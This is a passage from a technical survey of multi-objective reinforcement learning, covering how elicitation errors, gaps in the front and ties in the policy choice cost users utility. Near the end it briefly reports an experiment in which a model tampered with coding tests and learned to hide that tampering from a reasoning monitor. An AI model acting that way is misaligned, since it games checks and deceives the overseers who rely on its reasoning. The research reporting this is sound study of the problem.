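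Nobody would have noticed the elicitation error while B was missing. A developer who tested the elicited weights on {A, C} could conclude that they were good enough and later blame the worse result on adding B. The weights were already wrong, so the remedy is to elicit them again.

An error in the recorded values can mask the elicitation error in the same way. Suppose B is in S but its record understates the first value by 0.5, giving (8.5, 2). B's elicited utility is then 5.9, just below A's, so the user gets A again. Correcting the record but not the weights would bring back the loss of 0.5.

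Such cancellations are not a reason to leave errors in place, because the same gap harms a different user: someone with a true weight of 0.7 has a coverage loss of 0.9 when the set lacks B. The case for leaving out a policy is stronger when its values are very uncertain. Branke points out that removing such a policy can improve his measure of what users really get, even when the policy looks Pareto-optimal, because its true values may be far worse than its recorded ones.

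### A smooth front

With only three policies, small errors either change nothing or move the user to a completely different policy. On a smooth front with many policies, the two errors combine gradually. Suppose the front is a quarter circle, so that each value vector is (cos θ, sin θ) for some angle θ between 0 and π/2. Let the user's utility be linear with the weights (cos φ, sin φ). These weights have a length of 1 instead of a sum of 1, which makes the formulas simpler. The utility of the policy at θ is

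cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ = cos(θ − φ).

The best policy is at θ = φ and has a utility of 1. A policy x radians away from it loses 1 − cos x.

S contains a policy every h radians, and the elicited direction is wrong by Δ. Away from the ends of the front, the policy closest to the elicited direction is at most h/2 from it. It is therefore at most Δ + h/2 from the true direction, and the worst loss is

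1 − cos(Δ + h/2) ≈ Δ²/2 + h²/8 + Δh/2.

The first term is the loss from the wrong direction alone, and the second is the worst loss from the spacing alone. The third is a cross term that is nonzero only when both errors are present. With Δ = 0.1 and h = 0.2, each error alone causes a loss of at most about 0.005. Together they cause a loss of up to about 0.02, half of which comes from the cross term.

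The errors can also point in opposite directions. If the nearest available policy is 0.1 radians from the elicited direction, on the side of the true one, the user gets exactly the right policy and loses nothing. When the true direction is equally likely to fall anywhere between two policies, the two cases balance and the cross term averages out to zero. The average loss is then about

Δ²/2 + h²/24,

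or 0.0067 in this example, which is the sum of the two separate averages. So on a smooth front with many users, the losses can be very nearly additive on average, even though some users lose twice as much as the separate figures would suggest.

The additive bound is far too high here. For a user who values both objectives roughly equally, Lε is about 0.10 and the largest difference in the weight error between two policies is about 0.14, so the bound is close to 0.25, while the true maximum loss is 0.02. The bound grows in proportion to the errors, but near the top of a smooth curve the loss grows with their square. Halving both Δ and h therefore halves the bound but cuts the actual loss to a quarter. Halving only h reduces the worst loss from 0.02 to about 0.011, and further computation cannot bring it below 0.005 unless the elicited direction improves.

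### Utilities learned from comparisons

In the bounds so far, δ is given. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, by Drago and colleagues, traces the error from an expert's answers to the resulting policies. The expert compares two trajectories, which are records of what an agent did, and can prefer either one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better on a different objective.

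The model gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. If x is the vector of differences in utility between the trajectories on d objectives, the scores are:

- half the sum of x for preferring the first trajectory, and minus that for preferring the second
- a constant for calling them equally good
- g√d times the standard deviation of the entries of x, plus another constant, for calling them incomparable, where g measures the expert's sensitivity to conflict.

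The main result, Corollary E.5, bounds how far policies that are optimal under the learned rewards can be from Pareto-optimal under the true rewards. It covers two objectives with any weights, and three objectives with weights close enough to equal. It assumes that the expert answers according to this model and that each objective is a linear function of known trajectory features, with bounded parameters and features. The comparisons must vary enough to reveal these functions, and some pairs must have identical features. The objectives must also conflict, and the learner must fix g at a value no lower than the true one.

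The bound has two terms. One shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the number of comparisons, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. Drago and colleagues say a more refined analysis might improve this rate. The other term grows with the square root of the probability that the expert answers "incomparable", and more data doesn't reduce it. It arises because the fitting problem isn't convex, so a standard optimiser may stop at a local optimum. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give an efficient method that finds the global optimum and avoids this term, but they leave the problem open for three objectives. Both terms also get larger if one of the possible answers is very unlikely for some of the pairs shown.

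The corollary assumes exact planning with the learned rewards, so it doesn't include the other errors in the joint bound. If an imperfect planner returns a policy within ε′ of optimal for the learned weighted reward, the same proof works with ε′ added to the error from learning.

A larger gap is in matching policies to users. The probabilities depend only on the sum and the spread of the differences, so even with unlimited comparisons, the learner can't determine g or tell which learned objective matches which real one. If the learner sets g to twice its true value, the learned objectives conflict half as much as the real ones, and any weights the user enters act like weights half as far from equal.

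In the running example, suppose a user enters a weight of 0.7 on the first objective. With g set to twice its true value, this weight acts like 0.6 and still correctly selects B. If the two objectives are also swapped, it acts like 0.4 and selects C. C is Pareto-optimal, so the guarantee holds with no error, but C's utility for this user is 4.1, compared with 6.9 for B. The user loses 2.8 unless someone notices the swap.

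With three objectives, comparisons determine even less, because infinitely many rotations and reflections of the learned objectives fit the same answers. If the user's weights are far from equal, the resulting policy may not be Pareto-optimal. Another policy can then be better on every objective by up to a quarter of the largest objective range, and Drago and colleagues prove that this bound can't be improved in general.

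Users who weight all objectives equally avoid these problems, because neither a swap nor a change of spread affects the sum of the objectives. For them, the proof bounds the lost utility itself, and an imperfect planner adds at most ε′.

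## When a small elicitation error selects a distant policy

In the running example, where A = (6, 6), B = (9, 2) and C = (2, 9), an elicited weight of 0.57 on the first objective selects A and a weight of 0.58 selects B. A change of 0.01 in the estimate cuts the user's return on the second objective from 6 to 2.

### Weight regions

For linear utilities, each policy in S has a weight region, the set of weights at which no other member of S has a higher utility. C's region runs from 0 to 3/7, A's from 3/7 to 4/7 and B's from 4/7 to 1. Neighbouring regions meet at a switching weight, where their policies tie. B scores 3 more than A on the first objective and 4 less on the second, so they tie when 3w = 4(1 − w), which gives w = 4/7.

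Bachtler (2026) proves in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* that the same structure holds with more objectives. The region of weights where a policy is a best choice is convex, so if A is a best choice at two weight vectors, it is also a best choice at every weight vector between them. Two regions can overlap only along a shared face, where their policies tie. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, the regions divide it into polygons, and each border between two polygons is a line of switching weights.

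Policies that no linear utility selects, such as the one worth (5, 5) in earlier examples, have no region. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls them "unsupported", which is the standard term. If A were worth (5.5, 5.5), halfway between B and C, its region would be the single weight 0.5, where all three policies tie, and an elicited weight would almost never equal 0.5.

Without A in S, the choice switches only at weight 0.5, between B and C, and each objective changes by 7. With A in S, no switch changes any objective by more than 4.

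### The distance to a switch

The stability distance is the smallest change in the elicited weights that changes the selected policy. If S contains A and the elicited weight is 0.5, this distance is 1/14, or about 0.07. When the user's utility is linear and the recorded values are exact, an elicitation error smaller than the stability distance causes no selection loss. A developer can calculate the distance from û and S without knowing u.

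With more than two objectives, the quickest way to make another policy s overtake the selected policy ŝ is to move weight between two objectives: away from the one where ŝ has its largest advantage over s, and towards the one where it has its largest disadvantage. If dᵢ is ŝ's advantage on objective i, moving an amount t of weight reduces ŝ's lead by t times the difference between the largest and smallest dᵢ. The distance is therefore

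min over s in S of [û(ŝ) − û(s)] / [maxᵢ dᵢ − minᵢ dᵢ].

For A against B at equal weights, this gives 0.5/(4 + 3), which is 1/14 again. Weights can't go below zero, so the real distance may be larger than this value but never smaller.

A solution set with fewer policies has fewer switching weights, so a long distance to the nearest switch doesn't mean the set is good. If elicited weights are evenly spread, the average distance is 0.19 with A in S and 0.25 without it, but the jump at a switch is larger without A. On the quarter-circle front from the previous section, with a policy every h radians, the elicited direction is never more than h/2 from a switch, but each switch moves the choice by only h. The distance is useful only when reported with the change in the value vector at the nearest switch.

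### Gaps, flat fronts and units

Large jumps often occur because S has gaps. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) study finite problems in which the agent has some chance of starting in any state. They prove that neighbouring deterministic policies on the complete front almost always differ in the action they take in just one state. A small change in the weights that moves the selection to a neighbouring policy therefore almost always changes only that action. If S is missing nine consecutive policies, the policies on either side of the gap can differ in up to ten states. Even a change in one state can matter a great deal if the agent visits that state often or if everything later depends on it.

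When the front is nearly straight, a small elicitation error causes a large shift in the selected policy, even if S is complete. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, models fronts with the curve x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1, which is a straight line for a = 1 and bulges outwards more as a grows. The table applies his model to a user whose true weight on the first objective is 0.6 but whose elicited weight is 0.5.

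| Exponent a | Selected at 0.5 | Best at 0.6 | Share of utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (nearly straight) | (0.53, 0.53) | (0.99, 0.02) | 11% |
| 2 (quarter circle) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.83, 0.55) | 2% |
| 8 (nearly square) | (0.92, 0.92) | (0.94, 0.89) | 0.3% |

On the nearly straight front, an error of 0.1 in the weight moves the selection from a balanced policy to one that almost gives up the second objective. The selection changes continuously between them, but a developer who sees only these two policies couldn't tell this from a jump. If the front were exactly straight, all its policies would tie at a weight of 0.5, and the selection would jump from one end to the other as the weight crossed that value.

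The units of the objectives also matter when someone states the weights directly as numbers. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vacuuming robot that trades floor area cleaned against kilowatt-hours used. Li and colleagues point out that an objective recorded in large numbers can dominate the weighted sum even with a small weight.

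Suppose the first objective in the running example is recorded in units a tenth of the size, so that A becomes (60, 6), B (90, 2) and C (20, 9). A is now selected only for weights between 0.070 and 0.118, and a weight of 0.5 selects B. The policies and the user's preferences are unchanged, but expressing those preferences now requires a weight of 1/11, which is only 0.02 from the nearest switch instead of 0.07.

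The ratio of the two weights gives a measure without this problem. In the original units, equal weights have a ratio of 1, and the choice switches when the ratio rises to 4/3 or falls to 3/4. After the change of units, all three ratios are a tenth as large, so the choice still switches when the ratio changes by a factor of 4/3. Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid weights by limiting how much each objective can change the policy at each training step. These limits don't depend on the units, but they don't correspond to any weighting either, so a developer can't use them to choose from a finished set of policies.

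### Why utility is continuous but the choice is not

With S = {B, C}, the highest elicited utility is 5.507 at weights of both 0.499 and 0.501, but the selected policy is C at 0.499 and B at 0.501. By Berge's maximum theorem, if the utility changes continuously with the weights and the set of options is fixed and compact (as any finite set is), then the highest utility is continuous in the weights. The theorem guarantees less about the set of best options. A tiny change in the weights can't make a clearly inferior option best, but it can stop a tied option from being best. At 0.5, B and C are tied for best, and at 0.501 only B is best.

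*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning to explain why language models trained this way sometimes change their behaviour abruptly. The input is a reward function, and the output is the optimal policy for it. If no reward changes by more than some amount, the optimal value of each action in each state changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times that amount, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, changing the rewards by at most 0.001 changes these values by at most 0.1.

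The policy is stable only under a stronger condition. If every state has a single best action, and this remains true for all nearby reward functions, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward. With finitely many states and actions, a small enough change in the reward then leaves the policy unchanged, just as a small enough change in the weights does inside a weight region.

When two actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can always make the optimal policy jump from one to the other. To prove this, Xu raises the value of the action the policy doesn't take by a small amount x and solves for the reward function that would produce the new values. This function differs from the original reward by at most (1 + γ)x, but the optimal policy must now switch actions. Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't prevent a jump. With m tied actions,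 each has a probability of 1/m at the tie, and one of them has a probability of 1 after the change. The distance between the two distributions is (m − 1)/m, which is at least one half.

Adding a reward for randomness does restore continuity. In entropy regularisation, the agent maximises its reward plus α times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. The optimal policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value including the entropy reward for later steps. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than r, the probability of any set of actions in a given state changes by at most

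r / [2α(1 − γ)].

A larger α makes the policy more stable but also makes it take worse actions more often. The same formula applies to the choice between B and C, with û in place of Q, no later steps and α = 0.5. For a user whose true weight is 0.54, B is better than C by 0.56.

| Elicited weight | Probability of B | Expected loss | Loss if the highest û always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (correct) | 75% | 0.14 | 0 |
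| 0.501 | 51% | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.499 | 49% | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The random choice removes the jump between 0.499 and 0.501, but the user pays 0.14 even when the elicitation is perfect.

Continuity of the highest utility also depends on the options staying the same. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, describe an agent that can collect a reward of 10 by crossing a treadmill or a reward of 1 elsewhere. If the treadmill becomes slightly faster than the agent, the best achievable reward drops to 1. A small error in the model of the environment can therefore cause a large loss even when the preferences are exactly right.

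### How common ties are

Ingebrand and colleagues expect jumps to be sparse. In another of their examples, the reward is c times the agent's horizontal position, so the agent should go right when c is positive and left when it is negative, and the policy changes only at c = 0. They accept that someone could contrive a problem with more frequent jumps but report not seeing this in practice. Their expectation fits the case of a finite S, a linear û and two objectives, where the selected policy switches only at a few isolated weights.

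Ties are far more common when the reward records only success or failure. A language model can usually reach a correct answer by many routes, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise makes them all equally good. Xu argues that such rewards create ties in a great many states at once. Adjusting the weights cannot break these ties, because the tied routes have the same recorded value on every objective.

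Xu also tested sensitivity directly by training a large multimodal (text and image) model on safety, human-value and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each kind. A second training run slightly modified only the safety reward model, and scores shifted markedly across a range of safety and human-value benchmarks. A third run used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal, and its scores also differed greatly from those of the first run.

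These results show that the trained models were sensitive to small changes, but not that a tie was responsible. Xu doesn't measure how much the modification changed the rewards, so a steep but continuous response could have produced the same results. The comparison also uses only one model per condition, and Xu acknowledges that noise in training makes results vary between runs, although two different training frameworks gave similar final performance.

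### The case that jumps are harmless

Long before these experiments, decision analysts debated how much such errors matter in practice. v. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, held that maxima are inevitably quite flat, so a decision near the best one is nearly as good.

For linear utilities, an elicitation error changes the choice between two policies only if the true and elicited weights lie on opposite sides of the weight at which the user's preference switches. The true weight must then be closer to the switching weight than the error is large, and near the switching weight the two policies are almost equally good for the user. Between B and C, the loss is 14 times the distance from the true weight to 0.5, so an elicitation error of 0.02 causes a loss of less than 0.28. If A is in S, the loss at each switch grows only half as fast with distance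 from the switching weight.

Some psychologists went further and argued that the weights barely matter. They had found that equal weights predict outcomes such as success in graduate school almost as well as carefully fitted ones. McClelland objects that this relies on the attributes being positively correlated, as exam scores and grades are. Policies on a Pareto front differ because more of one objective means less of another.

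*Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) reports a simulation by David Seaver that supports McClelland. It compares the utilities of 1,000 options under a reference set of weights with their utilities under other weights. Each option has five attributes, and 100 of the options are not dominated.

| Weights compared with the reference | Correlation, all 1,000 options | Correlation, 100 undominated options |
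|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reference weights in reverse order | 0.16 | −0.27 |

They also give an example with eight cars, four of which are dominated. A buyer with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 on four attributes should take a car with a utility of 78.7. Equal weights select a car with a utility of 65.1 for this buyer, a loss of 17%. This elicitation error is large, however, and the choice changes only once the weights have moved 55% of the way from the buyer's to equal ones.

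Denver's choice of police handgun ammunition shows how different two nearly tied options can be. The police needed bullets that would stop an attacker but cause as little serious injury as possible. Experts rated 80 bullets, and McClelland finds that only three of them could maximize a linear utility. The table gives each one's values on the two attributes, scaled so that higher is better, and the range of weights for which it is selected.

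| Stopping power | Avoidance of injury | Weights on stopping power that select it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.33 |
| 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.54 to 1 |

If the true weight is 0.53 and the elicited weight is 0.55, the department buys the most injurious of the three bullets instead of a fairly mild one, but its linear utility falls by only 4%. The larger error of eliciting 0.6 when the true weight is 0.4 reduces linear utility by 36%.

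McClelland concludes that even rough weights usually suffice if they rank the attributes correctly. On a quarter-circle front with a true weight of 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the best utility. This is good evidence that small errors in the weights rarely reduce utility much, except on the nearly straight fronts discussed above. But all these calculations, including the 4% figure for the ammunition, assume that the user's true utility is linear in the recorded attributes.

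### When only the elicited utility has a tie

Two policies that tie under û may have very different values under u. Suppose the user's true utility u is the minimum of the two objectives, S is {A, B, C}, and the developer has fitted a linear û.

| Elicited weight | û of A | û of B | Selected policy | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 6 | 5.92 | A | 6 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 6 | 6.06 | B | 2 | 4 |

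The highest elicited utility rises by 0.06 while the user's true utility falls by 4. Reducing the elicitation error doesn't shrink this loss. Even if the two weights were 0.5714 and 0.5715, the first would select A and the second would select B, and the user would still lose 4 under B.

This doesn't contradict the bound of 2δ on the selection loss. With û scaled to fit u as closely as possible, 2δ is about 3.65 at a weight of 0.56 and 4 at 0.58. The fit was already poor at 0.56, but the error happened not to affect the choice. The argument that jumps are harmless therefore holds when û is close to u on every policy in S, which an accurate weight guarantees only if the form of û is right.

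The minimum is continuous, so the loss here comes entirely from the change of policy. A threshold can also cause a loss at one switching weight and none at another. If a user needs at least 5 on the second objective, moving from A to C still meets the requirement, but moving from A to B does not. The stability distance at equal weights is the same in both directions, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

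An unmodelled objective, such as the omitted one with a weight of 0.25 discussed earlier, matters most near a tie. At the switching weight between A and B, the recorded objectives favour neither policy. If A scores 8 on the omitted objective and B scores 2, choosing B lowers the user's utility by 1.5. If B had the higher score, switching from A to B would benefit the user, and û contains no information about which policy scores higher on the omitted objective. Xu proves a related result for trained policies. Suppose that, in a state the policy can reach, some action is optimal under the training reward and would improve on the policy's own choice under a missing part of the reward. Then the policy is suboptimal for the complete reward.

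A developer can also use this sensitivity deliberately. In an experiment Xu discusses, Aggarwal and Welleck rewarded a language model for correct answers and subtracted 0.0003 for each token (a word or part of a word) by which its reasoning missed a requested length. Before the penalty was added, many lengths of reasoning earned the same reward, and the small penalty per token was enough to make the model follow the request without becoming less accurate. The total penalty was not always negligible, since a miss of 1,000 tokens would reduce the reward by 0.3.

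Policies can also have almost the same recorded values and behave very differently. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues that Xu reanalyses, a model learned to pass coding tests by tampering with them. The researchers then added a penalty whenever a monitor detected the cheating in the model's written reasoning. The model solved more tasks honestly than before, but it also learned to tamper without revealing this in its reasoning, and the monitor almost never caught it. Honest solutions and concealed tampering could both pass the tests and avoid the penalty, so the reward hardly distinguished between them, although a user would. The experiment is weak evidence that a small perturbation caused a jump because, as Xu notes, the size of the change in the reward is unknown.

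## How large the losses are in experiments

Most experiments in multi-objective reinforcement learning measure only coverage loss, because they assume each simulated user gets the best member of S. Few measure what users get when the wrong member might be selected.

### Coverage with a perfect choice

In 2022, Reymond and colleagues compared their Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), which use a single network for the whole front, with two older methods. One is an evolution strategy that learns a distribution and samples policies from it. The other, the radial algorithm, trains a fixed number of separate policies, each aimed at a different region of the front. The table gives the average ε over five runs on Deep Sea Treasure, Minecart (described earlier) and Crossroad. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades treasure against fuel. In Crossroad, the agent controls traffic lights and trades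 the flow of cars against waiting time.

| Task | PCN | Evolution strategy | Radial algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Minecart | 0.27 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Crossroad | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

On Deep Sea Treasure, the radial algorithm found only the policies at the two ends of a ten-point front, yet its hypervolume was 98% of PCN's. A developer who looked only at hypervolume would not have noticed that the other eight points were missing.

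The same researchers built a grid world with two to nine objectives, whose exact front they could calculate. With up to four objectives, the evolution strategy matched or beat PCN on ε, although PCN generally had the smaller average shortfall. PCN had probably missed a few isolated points, and a single missed point is enough to give a poor ε. With five or more objectives, PCN was clearly better.

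Röpke and colleagues later tested IPRO, which bounds ε as it runs, with three learning algorithms as its solver. They compared it with PCN and with two methods built for linear utilities, GPI-LS and Envelope. MO-Reacher has four objectives, each to stay close to one of four balls arranged in a circle.

| Method | ε on Deep Sea Treasure | ε on MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 2.8 |
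| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| Envelope | 28.6 | 11.4 |

The linear methods do badly on Deep Sea Treasure because they cannot find the policies in the concave parts of its front, whatever weights they use. On MO-Reacher, changing IPRO's single-objective learner changes ε by a factor of five, so the learner's quality matters at least as much as the scheme that directs it. IPRO needs more training data than PCN because it learns one policy at a time.

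These figures can be used to compare methods within a study but not across studies. PCN's ε on Minecart, for example, was 0.27 in the first study and 0.67 in the second. The second study also plots maximal utility loss on a rescaled axis, so readers can see which method does better but not what share of their utility users lose.

More recent work tends to report expected utility, often as a rank. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) train one network with a smoothed Chebyshev utility, which avoids the jumps that linear weights can cause. For finite problems where policies may randomise, they prove that each preference has exactly one best value vector, and that this vector changes Lipschitz-continuously with the preference as long as every weight stays above some positive minimum. The proof doesn't cover neural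 networks, so they tested the method on eight tasks with discrete actions, using eight runs per task.

The proposed method had an average rank of 1.75 among six methods on hypervolume, and the next best had 3.00. On expected utility, its average rank was 3.12 and the others' were between 3.38 and 3.88, with uncertainties of about half a rank or more. Six equally good methods would each average 3.5. The larger fronts therefore brought little detectable benefit to the simulated users. Ranks also don't show how large a difference is, since a method can come first on every task by a negligible margin.

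### Policies that ignore or reverse the request

A network that takes the user's weights as an input also selects the policy, and it may not select the best one for those weights. Suppose a network can produce A, B and C but has B and C swapped, so that it runs C when the weight on the first objective is high and B when it is low. The standard formula gives it an expected utility of 7.29, the same as a perfect network, because the formula uses the best of the three vectors for each user. The policies the network runs give users an average utility of 3.86. A network that always ran A would give them 6.

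de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, looked for this problem in Tetris, Snake and a multiplayer battle game. They trained an agent that receives the weights and two that don't. One of the latter uses the same multi-objective algorithm with the weights withheld from the network, and the other is ordinary PPO, a standard single-objective method. They trained 30 agents of each kind per game, selected the best runs, and tested the agent that receives weights at 30 evenly spaced weight vectors. The table gives expected utility by the standard formula.

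| Game | Receives the weights | Weights withheld | Ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | 1.69 | 1.65 | 2.31 |
| Snake | 1.97 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| Tetris | 5.82 | 5.71 | 5.68 |

PPO scored highest in two of the three games, even though it can't respond to preferences, because it tended to find better policies overall.

As a remedy, they propose reporting the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. In Tetris, all three correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In the battle game, the correlation was 0.74 for experience points but only 0.06 for attacking towers. In Snake, it was 0.96 for avoiding death and −0.66 for eating corpses, so raising the weight on eating corpses tended to lower its return.

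A low correlation doesn't always mean the agent chose poor policies. With three objectives, even a perfect agent can score below 1, because the return on one objective also depends on how the remaining weight is split between the other two. But if an agent always ran the best policy for its weights, raising one weight while keeping the ratio of the others fixed could never lower that objective's return, so with evenly spread weights the correlation couldn't be negative, apart from sampling effects. The clearly negative correlation for corpses therefore shows that the agent often failed to run the best policy for the requested weights, though not how much utility was lost.

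How this failure fits into the joint bound depends on how the user chooses. If a developer measures the return at every setting of the weights and applies û to those measurements, a wrongly labelled setting does no harm. If the user enters weights and accepts the result, the loss is a selection loss, and it can occur even when δ is zero. The failure then counts as value-estimation error, because the user relies on an implicit record of what each setting will deliver. In the reversed network, the setting for B delivers C, so η is 7. An agent that ignores the weights has only one policy, and its fault appears in ε instead.

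### Training that abandons part of the front

A second study from 2026 identified a way that training can lose good policies. Many algorithms store past experience with the weights that applied at the time, and reuse it later. Some also relabel it, replacing the requested weights with ones that match the rewards the agent actually obtained. The idea comes from tasks with goals, where an agent that misses its target has still shown how to reach the place where it ended up. But if a hopping robot that has to balance speed against energy falls over after a few steps, its rewards reflect the fall, and relabelling treats them as the trade-off someone wanted.

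In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) tested four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, 36 settings in total. Each main comparison used at least 16 runs. Hindsight relabelling reduced expected utility in 19 settings, improved it in one and made no clear difference in 16. The largest reduction was four standard deviations. The one improvement was from 108 to 124.

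They counted the share of preferences for which the best utility on the final front was more than 10% below that of the same algorithm without relabelling. In the harmed settings, this share averaged 69%. The measure uses the best policy on each front, so users with these preferences would lose utility even if they chose perfectly. This is therefore a coverage loss, which corresponds to a larger ε. Because the comparison is with another trained front, it measures the loss that relabelling added, not the distance to the true optimum.

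Errors in the learned values didn't explain the damage. In 34 of the 36 settings, the training error was smaller on relabelled experience than on original experience, and it tended to be smallest where the damage was greatest. A developer who checked value estimates only on the training data could conclude that η was small while most of the front was disappearing.

The harm depended on replacing nearly all the original preferences. On one hopping task, relabelling half of the stored steps had no effect, relabelling three quarters reduced expected utility by 0.5 standard deviations, and relabelling all of them reduced it by 3.5 standard deviations. Bonin and colleagues therefore used a blend of three quarters requested weights and one quarter achieved weights. This restored 16 of the 19 harmed settings and cut the abandoned share from 69% to 6%, but it made one previously unaffected setting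 worse. They tested only continuous-control tasks with two or three objectives.

Their result conflicts with an earlier one. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026) reported in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that relabelling extended the front on several of the same tasks, including the hopping task where Bonin and colleagues found severe harm with the same base algorithm. The earlier study trained for twice as long and drew each front by pooling five runs. A pooled front can look complete even if every run has gaps, and a user normally gets the policies from one run. Pooling may explain part of the disagreement, but the earlier study also reports higher average utility, which pooling the plotted fronts doesn't obviously explain.

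### When wrong weights cost little

PPO's success without any preferences recalls the argument of v. Winterfeldt and Edwards that maxima are flat, so a moderately wrong decision loses little utility. The running example supports this for small errors. If S is {A, B, C}, users have evenly spread linear weights and every elicited weight is 0.1 too low, the average loss is 0.07, or 1% of the best achievable utility. But giving everyone equal weights selects A for every user and lowers average utility from 7.29 to 6, a loss of 18%.

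McClelland's objection, that equal weights work well only when the attributes are positively correlated, applies directly to a-posteriori selection. If three policies were worth (2, 2), (6, 6) and (9, 9), any weights would select the last one, and an elicitation error would cause no loss. But these policies can't all be on a Pareto front, because (9, 9) dominates the other two. Across A, B and C, the correlation between the two objectives is −0.99.

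The PPO result is weaker support for flat maxima than it looks, because PPO was compared with an agent that played worse and, in two games, responded to some of its weights poorly or in reverse. The result shows that a good compromise can beat a poorly trained set of alternatives.

### Both errors in one experiment

Botros and colleagues come closest to testing the two errors together. They first measured coverage alone, for a simulated vehicle that trades off path length, comfort and, in the harder versions, other objectives. The table compares uniform weights with weights chosen by their regret-based method, using the largest regret over 1,000 random weight vectors, averaged over random destinations.

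| Objectives | Plans computed | Uniform weights | Regret-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

With three objectives, 15 more uniform samples barely helped because many of them led to nearly the same plan. On a delivery problem with 20 vehicles and 20 stops, the version adapted to inexact solvers matched 22 uniform samples with only 7 samples when the solver ran for 1,000 iterations. Its advantage over uniform sampling was smaller when the solver stopped after 10 iterations.

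In an experiment with four objectives and 24 plans, knowing roughly what users want helped or hurt depending on how the algorithm used that knowledge. Each method's score was its largest regret after multiplying regret by the probability density of the weights, so lower is better. Drawing weights from the users' distribution scored 1.49, worse than the 0.49 for uniform weights, because the samples clustered around the average user. Multiplying the regret bound for each region of weights by the region's probability lowered the score to 0.21.

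They then added elicitation. A simulated user with hidden weights over four objectives answered ten questions, each comparing two plans, and the algorithm estimated the weights from the answers. The plans came from either the uniform or the regret-based set, in several sizes. They measured the total loss as the true cost of the selected plan divided by the lowest possible cost.

The regret-based plans led to lower cost whether the algorithm chose its questions at random or to reduce regret. With the uniform plans, the cost stopped falling before it reached the optimum, because the algorithm can't select a plan that isn't in the set, however many answers it gets. Larger sets slowed learning slightly because there were more plans to tell apart. Adding policies can thus reduce the coverage loss but leave more selection loss after a fixed number of questions.

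The experiment is a limited test of joint loss. The user never answered wrongly, so the elicitation error came only from asking too few questions. Half of the candidate users had weights taken from the regret-based set, so many of them fell where the uniform set had gaps. The researchers reported only the total loss, without splitting it into coverage and selection loss.

Experiments on interactive optimisation add noisy answers, but the preferences also steer the search, so an elicitation error can lead to a coverage error. *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank* (2022) tested three such algorithms with simulated users who were more likely to err when two options were similar. Two performed well despite the errors. The third, whose search depended more on the learned preferences, tolerated mild inconsistency but performed poorly when the noise was large.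 *Interactive Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization via Progressively Learned Value Functions* (2018) used noise that decreased during the run, to imitate a user who gradually learns what is possible.

Narrowing the search slowly offers some protection. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns a decision tree from a user's comparisons and narrows the search more slowly than the rival methods tested. The algorithm was better at finding the user's favourite solution, although the average solution in its final set was slightly worse. That tradeoff suits a user who needs only one policy.

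Branke isolates the effect of the recorded values by keeping the set fixed and varying only η. Besides the linear and Chebyshev users described earlier, he simulates users who each have a target point on the front and pick the solution that appears closest to it. As η rises from 0.01 to 0.2, the apparent total shortfall from the targets drops by a third, but the true shortfall of the chosen solutions rises by 29%.

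No published experiment seems to vary the quality of the front and the size of the elicitation error independently and report the loss for every combination. The running example illustrates what such results would look like, using losses calculated for evenly spread users with linear utilities whose elicited weights are all too low by the same amount.

| Error in the weight | Average loss, {A, B, C} | Average loss, {B, C} | Worst loss, {A, B, C} | Worst loss, {B, C} |
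|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

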